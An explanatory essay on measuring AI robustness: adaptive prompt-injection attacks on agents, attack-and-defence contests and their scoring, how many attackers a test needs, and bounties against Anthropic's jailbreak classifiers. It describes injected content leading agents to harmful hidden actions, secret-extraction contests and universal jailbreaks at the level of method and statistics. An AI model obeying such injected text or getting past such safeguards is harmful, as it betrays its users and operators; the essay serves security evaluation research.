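The results refute twelve claims, but they are weaker evidence about defences in general, because Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve to cover a range of techniques, not at random. Even a random sample of twelve would miss every sound defence about 7% of the time if one defence in five were sound. The 2018 study, in which two of nine defences held, is a better guide to the overall rate because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria.

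Nasr and colleagues also deliberately left out plan-then-execute defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions cannot add new actions. They did so because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The choice is reasonable, but it means the result does not extend to this type of defence. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had also worked on CaMeL, but two others had written up defences that the paper broke.

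Attackers also have an interest in the outcome, since a paper that breaks twelve out of twelve defences attracts more attention than one that breaks seven. But while a rerun cannot confirm a claim of robustness, anyone with access to the system can check a successful attack by running it again, as defence authors were able to do in 2020.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the conflict of interest. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four main studies from 2017 to 2025. The outsiders had no stake in most of the defences, but they were also unusually skilled, and they attacked after the defences were finished. We can't separate the effects of independence, skill and timing from these studies. An outside test by beginners might make a defence look as strong as its inventors' own test does.

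### Attackers with few resources

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, but many of their attacks needed few queries. The median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 for each combination of model and defence, excluding scenarios that the search never broke.

These queries were unusually informative, however, because they returned the agent's responses and, for the detectors, a confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may see neither, and repeated attempts may alert the victim, though an attacker who can get a copy of the same system can practise on it first. Information about how the defence worked also helped. Against MELON on one open model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% with it.

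Adaptive attacks also succeed more often when they get more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

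Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers, but detectors can also make an agent less useful. PIGuard, which resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Defences and outside tests in 2026

Some defence teams now test their own defences harder. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a separate attacker against each defended model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also reports trials of a published adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence the attack never received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. Practice still varies. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent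 Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), one recent defence for web agents had been prepared for adaptive text attacks, a second had been tested against one fixed instruction aimed at it, and the work on a third had not considered tailored attacks.

Other researchers have retested seven of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, using a small open model. Their paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), again concludes that a defence chosen for its static score can fail once the attacker adapts. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had their own reason to welcome poor scores for the others.

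The most encouraging results are for defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, which checks each action an agent wants to take against fixed rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker can always reuse a static attack, so the lower figure mainly means that the new attack was weaker than the old ones. Narisetty and colleagues call the test a single small data point because they used one weak model and one attack template.

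*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only one defence leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, and it used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it. Such a check suits a secret that the defender can specify in advance, but is harder to write for an agent that has to decide whether an email is appropriate.

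A developer's own tests can also produce unwelcome results. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested four versions of the company's Gemini model with the protections outside the model switched off. Recent Gemini models had resisted more than 99% of attacks carried over from a public contest, but a group of cooperating AI agents could still find injections that worked. According to the paper, outsiders find such tests hard to repeat because most teams that build adaptive attackers keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. The one openly available attacker that the researchers could run had a very low success rate, even against older models. An outsider who wants to check a new defence may therefore have to build an attacker first.

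## How do attack-and-defence contests score the two sides?

A contest gives many outsiders a reason to build attacks at the same time, and other teams a reason to build defences against them. If every attack is tested against every defence, the organisers must turn a large table of results into a ranking, and two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same defences very differently.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

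In 2017, Google's AI research group Google Brain organised an attack-and-defence contest for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues describe its three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, teams wrote programs that altered photographs to make a classifier give any wrong label. In the targeted attack track, the programs had to make the classifier give a specific wrong label chosen by the organisers. In the defence track, teams wrote classifiers to label the altered photographs correctly.

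The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The non-targeted attack teams had 153 members, the targeted attack teams had 107 and the defence teams had 187, according to *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for a contest the following year. Some people entered more than one track.

Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them. The organisers gave the teams 1,000 images to practise on and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. None of the images came from a public collection, so nobody could prepare for the test images. Teams could also try out their programs in three optional development rounds before the deadline on 1 October.

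For the final, the organisers split the secret images into batches of 100. For each batch, they randomly set the most any pixel could change to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each attack program received the images and the limit and had 500 seconds to alter the batch. The organisers trimmed any change over the limit, then ran every defence on every altered image.

The attack programs had no access to the defences, even through queries, so attackers had to rely on transfer. Neither side could respond to the other's final entries, because everyone had the same deadline and nobody saw what their opponents submitted. The time limit also restricted the attackers. The winning non-targeted attack typically took 423 seconds per batch and the third-placed one 497, so a longer limit might have allowed stronger attacks.

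### Average score and worst-case score

As before, r(d, a) is the robust accuracy of defence d under attack a. Let A be the set of attacks and D the set of defences, with |A| and |D| the number in each. The organisers ranked defences by their average score,

average(d) = (1/|A|) × sum over a in A of r(d, a)

and non-targeted attacks by the average share of images on which they fooled a defence,

average(a) = (1/|D|) × sum over d in D of (1 − r(d, a))

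A targeted attack earned a point only if the defence gave the specific wrong label that the organisers had picked.

After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score for each defence, its accuracy against the single most damaging attack:

worst(d) = min over a in A of r(d, a)

This is the R(S) of the earlier section, with the contest entries as the set of attacks.

An attack or defence counted towards the other side's scores only if it had processed every image. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted. This rule kept crashes from distorting the results, but a strong attack that ran out of time on one batch would be left out of both the average and the worst case.

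The two scores gave very different pictures of the leading defences:

| Rank by average score | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 (organisers' best sample defence) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence labelled 95.3% of altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% against its most damaging attack. The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case score, 53.6%, though its average was 8 points below the winner's.

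Each defence's score was an average over 145 attacks, so one very damaging attack barely lowered it. Without the attack that harmed it most, the winning defence would have averaged 95.9% instead of 95.3%. Many of the other attacks were weak. The average also included targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues call much weaker than non-targeted ones. Even in the non-targeted track, about half of the entries did worse than a simple one-step gradient attack, which came 44th and was the best of the sample attacks that the organisers gave everyone at the start.

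The winning defence suited this scoring rule. It used a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes from each image before it is classified. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) explains that the team trained the denoiser on 14 kinds of attack, most of which used gradients from several models at once. A defender who can guess what most rivals will submit can get a high average by training against those attacks, because a single unexpected attack lowers the average only slightly.

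Ranking attacks by their average score also hid weak worst-case results. The winning non-targeted attack fooled defences on 78.2% of images on average, but on only 13.6% against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up averaged 77.7% and fooled its most resistant defence on 34.1% of images.

### How weak attacks can raise a score

Suppose defence X gets 95% of images right against a common weak attack and 12% against a strong one, while defence Y gets 60% and 54%. The scores then depend on how many contestants submit each kind of attack:

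| Attacks submitted | X, average | Y, average | X, worst case | Y, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weak, 1 strong | 53.5% | 57.0% | 12% | 54% |
| 2 weak, 1 strong | 67.3% | 58.0% | 12% | 54% |
| 9 weak, 1 strong | 86.7% | 59.4% | 12% | 54% |

X overtakes Y on average once weak attacks exceed about 55% of the entries. In the last row, X leads by 27 points, although neither defence has changed and the strong attack still gets past X almost every time. X therefore looks better in the contest with ten attackers than in the one with two.

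If a defence has an average accuracy of m over n attacks and a new attack leaves it with accuracy r, the new average is m + (r − m)/(n + 1). The average rises whenever the new attack does less harm than the earlier attacks did on average. Adding strong attacks lowers it, and X would average 20.3% against one weak attack and nine strong ones. Adding weak attacks, however many, can't raise the worst-case score.

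The average measures how a defence would do against an attack picked at random from those submitted. That might be useful to a company whose opponents each use whatever method they happen to know. But attackers can copy each other. The 2017 rules required teams to publish their code, and a contest the next year, CAAD 2018, had nearly identical rules. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by the team that won both of that contest's attack tracks, says entrants could build directly on the 2017 solutions. Once the strongest attack is public, the number of people who didn't think of it matters much less.

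A worst-case score depends on a single entry, so a defence's score may change drastically depending on whether one team enters. Worst-case scores also cannot rank contestants when every contestant fails completely at least once. Kurakin and colleagues had this problem with the targeted attacks, all of which had a worst-case score of zero.

The 53.6% was not a guaranteed minimum for the 24th-placed defence. Attackers earned points for fooling all the defences, so they had little reason to study an unusual one, and they couldn't have queried it anyway.

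### Later contests

Later organisers changed what attackers could see and when they moved, as well as the scoring.

| Contest | Order of play | Attackers' access to defences | Basis for ranking defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Same deadline for both sides | None | Average accuracy over all attacks |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Same deadline, but attack programs then query each model | Final label only, up to 1,000 queries per image | Typical size of the smallest change that fools the model |
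| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, proposed in 2018 | Attackers move second and have 90 days | Everything | Whether anyone finds a single confident mistake |
| Financial-transactions tournament, 2023 paper | Finalists on both sides submit, in two rounds | None to rivals' models | Average over finalists' attacks |
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | Attackers move second | The defended model's replies | Number of teams that break the defence |

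#### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Brendel and colleagues thought the 2017 contest was too easy for defenders. An attacker who can't query a model has to produce changes that work on many models, which they considered much easier to resist than an attack aimed at one model. In their contest, an attack program could therefore send each model up to 1,000 inputs per image and see the label returned for each input. Attackers and defenders still had the same deadline, but the attack program could adjust its changes to each model, so in this respect the attack moved after the defence.

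The contest set no fixed limit on how much an attack could change an image. To score a model, the organisers ran the five best non-targeted attacks on each image and recorded the smallest change that fooled the model. The model's score was the median size of these changes, so higher was better. An attack's score was the median size of the changes it needed to fool the five best models, so lower was better.

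The contest used the worst case over attacks for each image, then scored the model by the median over images. The organisers chose the median to keep a few extreme images from deciding the result. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), the contest's web page, an image that the model mislabelled without any attack counted as zero. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five images are 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5 for one model, and 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3 for another. The first model wins with a median of 3 against 2.5, even though it mislabels two of the five images without any attack.

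Using only the five best attacks solves the problem of weak entries, but the organisers first had to find those five. In the final report, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) calculate that a full comparison of 100 attacks and 100 models on 200 images could take one graphics processor 925 days. The organisers instead began with ten images, kept the better half of the entries, and repeated this with more images until ten models and ten attacks remained, which cut the maximum to 82 days. However, an attack that is very effective against one model but poor against the rest would probably be eliminated early, even though a worst-case score needs to include such attacks.

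The contest received well over 3,000 submissions. The defence track had 352 participants, the non-targeted attack track 96 and the targeted track 63. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum won the defence track with a form of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper on the team's method, reports that the average change needed to fool the winning model was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

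Few of the leading defenders seem to have copied the 2017 winner's use of a denoiser. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by the runners-up in the targeted attack track, mentions that most winning models used a form of adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". This fits the organisers' view that attacks that use queries are harder to resist, although teams may have had other reasons for dropping denoisers.

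After the contest, the organisers also tested the three winning defences with white-box attacks. Only a small part of their gains over the sample defences carried over. The winning attacks, using only 1,000 queries per image, had come much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the sample attacks had. A defence's ranking therefore showed how well it resisted attackers with restricted access, but was a much weaker guide to how it would perform if its internals leaked.

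#### Unrestricted Adversarial Examples

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the defender builds a classifier that looks at a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker may submit any picture that human judges unanimously agree clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. The defence is broken if the classifier confidently mistakes one for the other even once, so the scoring uses no averages or medians.

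Each defence must first label at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures correctly, because a classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake. It must also withstand every picture that earlier attackers used successfully. The defender then publishes the complete code and the trained model. Half of the prize money goes to the first defender whose model survives 90 days with a bounty on it, and the other half to attackers who break defences.

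These rules nearly match the strict definition of robustness. They also let attackers move second, with white-box access and plenty of time. But people have to judge every picture, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day. Scoring is also all or nothing. A defence that fails on one strange photograph in its third month gets the same result as one that fails on the first day, except for any smaller prizes the organisers choose to give.

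Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted to see defences that could beat three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues expected many entries to be tailored to those attacks without solving the real problem. As an example, they built a classifier that added random noise to the picture and rounded its own outputs to 0 or 1. It stopped two of the three attacks, one of them through gradient masking.

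An early warm-up entry from Google Brain, a standard image network, scored from 98.8% down to 2.5% depending on the test, according to the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. The contest proper, with attackers on one side and defenders on the other, will begin once someone has conclusively solved the warm-up, according to the same page. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* on Good First Issue, a listing of software projects. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the contest proper never opened.

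#### The financial-transactions tournament

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on bank data. A model predicts whether a client will fail to repay a loan from a record of at least 300 of the client's transactions. An attacker may change up to ten of these transactions, within limits that keep the amounts plausible.

The organisers measured models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random client who defaulted than to a random client who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. An attack's score was the drop it caused in AUC. A defence's score was 2cr/(c + r), the harmonic mean of its AUC on ordinary data, c, and its AUC on attacked data, r. This mean is low if either AUC is low. A model with c = 0.72 and r = 0.24 scores 0.36, whereas a simple average would give 0.48.

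In the preliminary phase, the organisers gave attackers white-box access to a model and ran a simple attack against defenders. The ten best participants in each track advanced to the tournament with two entries each. Attackers submitted altered transactions, defenders submitted models, and the organisers scored every pair and ranked attackers and defenders by their average scores. They ran two such rounds but saw negligible improvement in the second.

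The attack track had 58 participants and 649 submissions, and the defence track had 42 participants. With white-box access, the best attack lowered the organisers' model's score from about 0.69 to about 0.25, well below 0.5, which means the model mostly ranked clients in the wrong order. In the tournament, where attackers had no access to the rival models, attacks lowered the score by only about 0.05 on average.

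Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence. The contest supports this only for attackers with very few tries, since the finalists couldn't query a rival's model repeatedly. In the 2018 image contest, where attack programs had 1,000 queries per image, secrecy gave much less protection.

Average and worst-case scores can rank models in the same order, as they did when the organisers tested six models against seven attacks after the tournament. The winning defence team's method, which filtered out suspicious transactions, came first with an average of 0.741 and a worst case of 0.715. But none of the seven attacks used that model to guide its search, while the bottom two models both faced attacks guided by their own outputs. The order therefore partly reflects which models the attackers had copies of.

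#### The SaTML capture-the-flag contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack-and-defence contest for chatbots at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers put a secret six-character code into a chatbot's hidden instructions. Defenders tried to keep the chatbot from revealing the code, and attackers tried to get it out.

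In the defence phase, teams could add to the chatbot's instructions, write a short program to filter its answers, and have a language model edit them. The organisers then checked that the chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything would never reveal the code. Of 72 defences from 39 teams, 44 passed.

The attackers moved second and had two overlapping phases. In the reconnaissance phase, they could chat with each defence as much as they liked, but the secret in these chats was a random practice code. In the evaluation phase, each defence had a fixed secret, and attackers lost points for every chat. Attackers could therefore adapt to each defence before trying to extract its real secret, but they still scored higher if they needed fewer chats in the evaluation phase.

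A team that extracted a secret after c scored chats received 1,050 − 50c points, or nothing if that was negative. The first three teams to break a defence also received bonuses, normally 200, 100 and 50 points. The organisers then multiplied the total by 0.85 once for every team that had broken the defence so far. For example, a team that is the first to break a defence, after three chats, has (1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85 = 935 points. If a second team succeeds later, the first team's points fall to 795. This gave attackers a good reason, absent from the 2017 scoring, to work on defences that no other team had broken.

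The same multiplier ranked the defences, so the best defence was the one that the fewest teams had broken. A strict worst-case score could not have separated them, because attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. But the count does not adjust for how many teams attacked each defence, so a defence could rank well only because most teams ignored it. On average, about 27 of the 65 teams in the attack phase attacked each defence, based on 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence it attacked.

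Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, finished in the top three in both attack and defence. Teams had also done well on both sides in earlier contests. One team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks in 2017, and the winning defenders of 2018 also won the targeted attack track. Skill is the obvious explanation, but building a defence may also help a team attack others. Debenedetti and colleagues report that participants often assumed, correctly, that others would build defences similar to their own. Several of the leading defences, for instance, used false codes as decoys. The organisers gave teams no points for breaking their own defences.

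The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, but Nasr and colleagues' human red teamers were also completely successful in 2025.

In 2024, the attackers' success rate also depended heavily on what counted as an attempt. Attackers held 137,063 chats, including practice chats, and 5,461 of these led to a correct code, a success rate of 4%. If each pair of a team and a defence counts as one attempt, however long the team kept trying, the rate is 51%. Every defence was broken by at least one team, so the rate per defence is 100%. The 4% figure might matter most to an operator who locks out a user after one suspicious chat, but the 100% figure is more relevant if a single leak makes the secret worthless.

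## Does an evaluation get stronger with more attackers?

A worst-case score changes as soon as one person succeeds, so the value of extra attackers depends on the chance that at least one of them will. Suppose n people attack a system independently and each has probability p of breaking it. The earlier formula for repeated tries also works for people, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

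If each attacker independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% with ten attackers, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. Each extra attacker adds less than the one before. Going from 100 attackers to 200 raises the chance by 23 points, but going from 400 to 500 raises it by only one point.

The number of attackers an evaluation needs therefore depends on how rare the necessary skill is. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 11 tasks that involved attacking AI systems. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of the participants completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one. A random group of eight participants would have had a 96% chance of including someone who could solve the final task, so hundreds more people add almost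 nothing at that level of difficulty. If only one person in 300 could find a weakness, the organiser would need about 900 people for a 95% chance of finding it. Counting all 504 registrations as attackers would also overstate the strength of the test.

The formula also implies that if n people all fail, p may still be as high as about 3/n, because at that value all of them would fail about 5% of the time. So even after 100 people fail, 3% of similar people might still be able to break the system. If 10,000 such people later attack it, about 300 might succeed.

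### More attempts or more people?

A thousand attempts by one person can be much less likely to break a system than one attempt each by a thousand people, because one person's attempts all depend on that person's skill. Suppose 5% of people can break a system and succeed on 10% of their attempts, while everyone else always fails. The average attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5%, and at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed with probability 99%. If one randomly chosen person made all thousand attempts, that probability would be about 5%.

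Suppose ten people make 100 attempts each. A capable person is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, so the result depends on whether the ten include such a person. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and more attempts by the same ten people would barely raise it. If 100 people make ten attempts each, a capable person has a 65% chance of succeeding, so a person picked at random has a 3.3% chance. The chance that at least one of the 100 breaks the system is then 96%.

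Giving each attacker only a few attempts also has a drawback if attackers need time to learn how a system responds. Suppose a capable attacker's first nine attempts always fail, and each later one succeeds with probability 10%. The table compares several ways to divide 1,000 attempts.

| People | Attempts each | Chance of a success, no learning needed | Chance of a success, first nine attempts fail |
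|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 20 | 89% | 83% |
| 100 | 10 | 96% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99% | 0% |

With a learning period, the best of these four options is 50 people with 20 attempts each. A larger crowd would be better if every member had enough time, but an organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between more people and more time for each.

These calculations treat attackers as independent. If 100 attackers have all learned from the same guide and try the same methods, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds is closer to the chance for a single attacker.

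### A contest with 464 attackers

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public contest with enough recorded attempts to compare with this arithmetic. The contest ran for three weeks on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents based on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email, others worked on code, and others operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

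In each scenario, the attacker could write one fixed part of the material the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The attacker saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed. In most scenarios, the agent's answer to the user also had to show no sign of the manipulation. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and asked suppliers to switch off any separate filters.

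After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts from 464 participants remained, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. An attempt was a single interaction with one model in one scenario. Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among those submissions was 12.8%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

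#### Successes grew with attempts

For every model, total successes rose roughly in line with attempts. The attackers did not seem to run out of successful attacks, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

But a steady rise in successes doesn't show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. An attacker who finds one weakness can reuse it in another scenario or with slightly different wording, and the organisers removed only exact copies. If attackers found a single weakness on the first day and used it with a constant success rate, the graph of successes would still be a straight line. For several models, successes rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found an effective method around then and reused it. The organisers also released the scenarios in waves, which gave participants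 new targets before they had exhausted the old ones.

#### A few people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If these were largely the same people, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, and they had more successes mainly because they made far more attempts.

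To invite only the 50 most active participants instead of holding a public contest, the organisers would have had to know in advance who those 50 would be. A random sample of 50 from the 464 participants would have included only about five of the 50 most active.

The attacks that worked in the most scenarios give a better reason to invite many people. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of successful, nearly identically worded attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The four families that covered the most scenarios each came from a single person, a different one each time, while nine people contributed to the fifth.

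If the organisers had admitted a random half of the participants, each of the four families with a single contributor would have had a 50% chance of being missed, and the chance of finding all four would have been only about 6%. The fifth family had nine contributors, so the chance of missing it would have been about 0.2%. These figures may overstate the loss, because someone else might have found the same method later. Even so, a contest half the size could have had thousands of successes and still missed the attack that worked in the most scenarios.

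#### Why there was no correlation with the number of attackers

Dziemian and colleagues also compared each model's attack success rate with the number of people who had attacked it and found no clear correlation. They take this as a sign that the scores differ because of the models themselves, not because some models drew more attackers. That interpretation is reasonable, but the result provides very little evidence about whether more attackers make a better test.

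One problem is that the number of attackers hardly varied, with most models facing between 130 and 160. If each attacker had a 1% chance of finding a particular weakness, 130 attackers would have a 73% chance of finding it and 160 would have an 80% chance. The success rates of the 13 models differed by a factor of 17, which would easily hide such a small effect.

The choice of score matters even more. Doubling the number of similar attackers should roughly double both successes and attempts, so the attack success rate stays about the same, even though at least one success becomes more likely. To measure the effect of adding attackers, an evaluator would have to count how many scenarios at least one attacker had broken, or how many different weaknesses the attackers had found.

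The comparison also involved different models, and participants could choose which to attack. For a fairer test, an evaluator could draw random groups of 10, 50 and 100 participants from the records of one model and count the scenarios each group broke.

### A bigger contest and a shorter one

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest, which Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. They could attack through the chat or through material that the agent read. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, which participants could appeal to human experts.

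More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The later contest had less than a quarter as many participants, but its success rate was almost the same, at 3.2%. The models and rules differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the success rate being a poor measure of what a larger crowd adds. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, calculated per user session instead of per attempt.

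Coverage differed more between the two contests. Attackers broke every model on every target behaviour in the earlier contest, but broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios in the later one. One possible reason is that the earlier contest had about 82,000 attempts per model and the later one about 21,000. But the later contest also used newer models and usually required the attack to stay hidden, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra attempts contributed.

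The 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 average about 324 per scenario. If attackers had spread them evenly and each attempt had the model's overall 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have survived by luck. Instead, 24 survived, so some scenarios were probably much harder than others or got much less attention. Even 324 independent failures in one scenario would be consistent with a success rate as high as about 0.9% per attempt, and these attempts were not independent, because many came from the same people.

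The Generative Red Team Challenge at the DEF CON 31 security conference in 2023 had more participants than either contest but gave each of them very little time. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each person had one 50-minute slot and faced a language model chosen at random. The challenge used eight models and 21 kinds of test, such as getting a model to reveal credit card numbers or make discriminatory statements. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 users, who sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about 73 messages and eight conversations per person.

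If everyone had used their full slot, they would have spent about 1,870 hours in total. An even split would have given each combination of model and test about 104 conversations. The exercise could therefore expose common faults in many areas, but nobody had time to study a well-defended model.

Some participants used their fifty minutes to ask questions that a security specialist might not have thought of. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history. The organisers also brought in 220 community college students and others from groups that technology projects often leave out, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Fifty minutes is enough for a person to notice a biased or false answer about a familiar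 subject, so many short sessions may be better than a few long ones for finding faults of this kind.

These models are now far out of date. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organise the 2023 event, worked with the US standards institute NIST on an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to test three language models.

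### Anthropic's closed bounty and public trial

Two tests by the AI company Anthropic show that some weaknesses take much longer than 50 minutes to find. Attackers tried to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that block dangerous content in users' messages and a model's answers. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that could get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction.

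*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed bug bounty, a programme that pays invited outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic then ran a public trial from 3 to 10 February 2025 and published the results in a blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Closed bounty | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 183 active, out of 405 invited and 800 applicants | 339 |
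| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback to attackers | Usually one retry, after learning which answers counted | Automatic grading during the trial |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The counts of people are not quite comparable. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. For the public trial, a chart in Anthropic's post shows that 339 people got past the first question, so more may have tried and failed. The hours are also rough estimates. For the closed bounty, the 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate depends partly on participants' own reports of their time.

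In the closed bounty, participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as that model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their own reports combined.

In the public trial, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of which was a team of two, passed them on the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported that nobody had passed all eight, despite hundreds of attackers and a large share of the 3,700 hours. Because the participants were the same and only the time differed, this supports running longer tests more than it supports adding attackers.

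The public trial had almost twice as many people as the closed bounty, but this may not explain the different outcomes, because the tests also differed in ways that could have made the public trial easier. The closed bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The public trial apparently used a more practical version, which would have had to let more through. The public trial's questions were also only about chemical weapons, and attackers quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough.

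The difference may also be due to chance. In the public trial, one participant or team in 339 found a universal jailbreak. At the same success rate, there was a 58% probability that all 183 active participants in the closed bounty would fail. Their failure is also compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% among similar people, more than five times the rate in the public trial.

#### What later bounties found

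*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later bounties on four versions of the system. It counts an attack as high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Queries by attackers | High-risk attacks found | High-risk attacks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
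|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Output checked together with input | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

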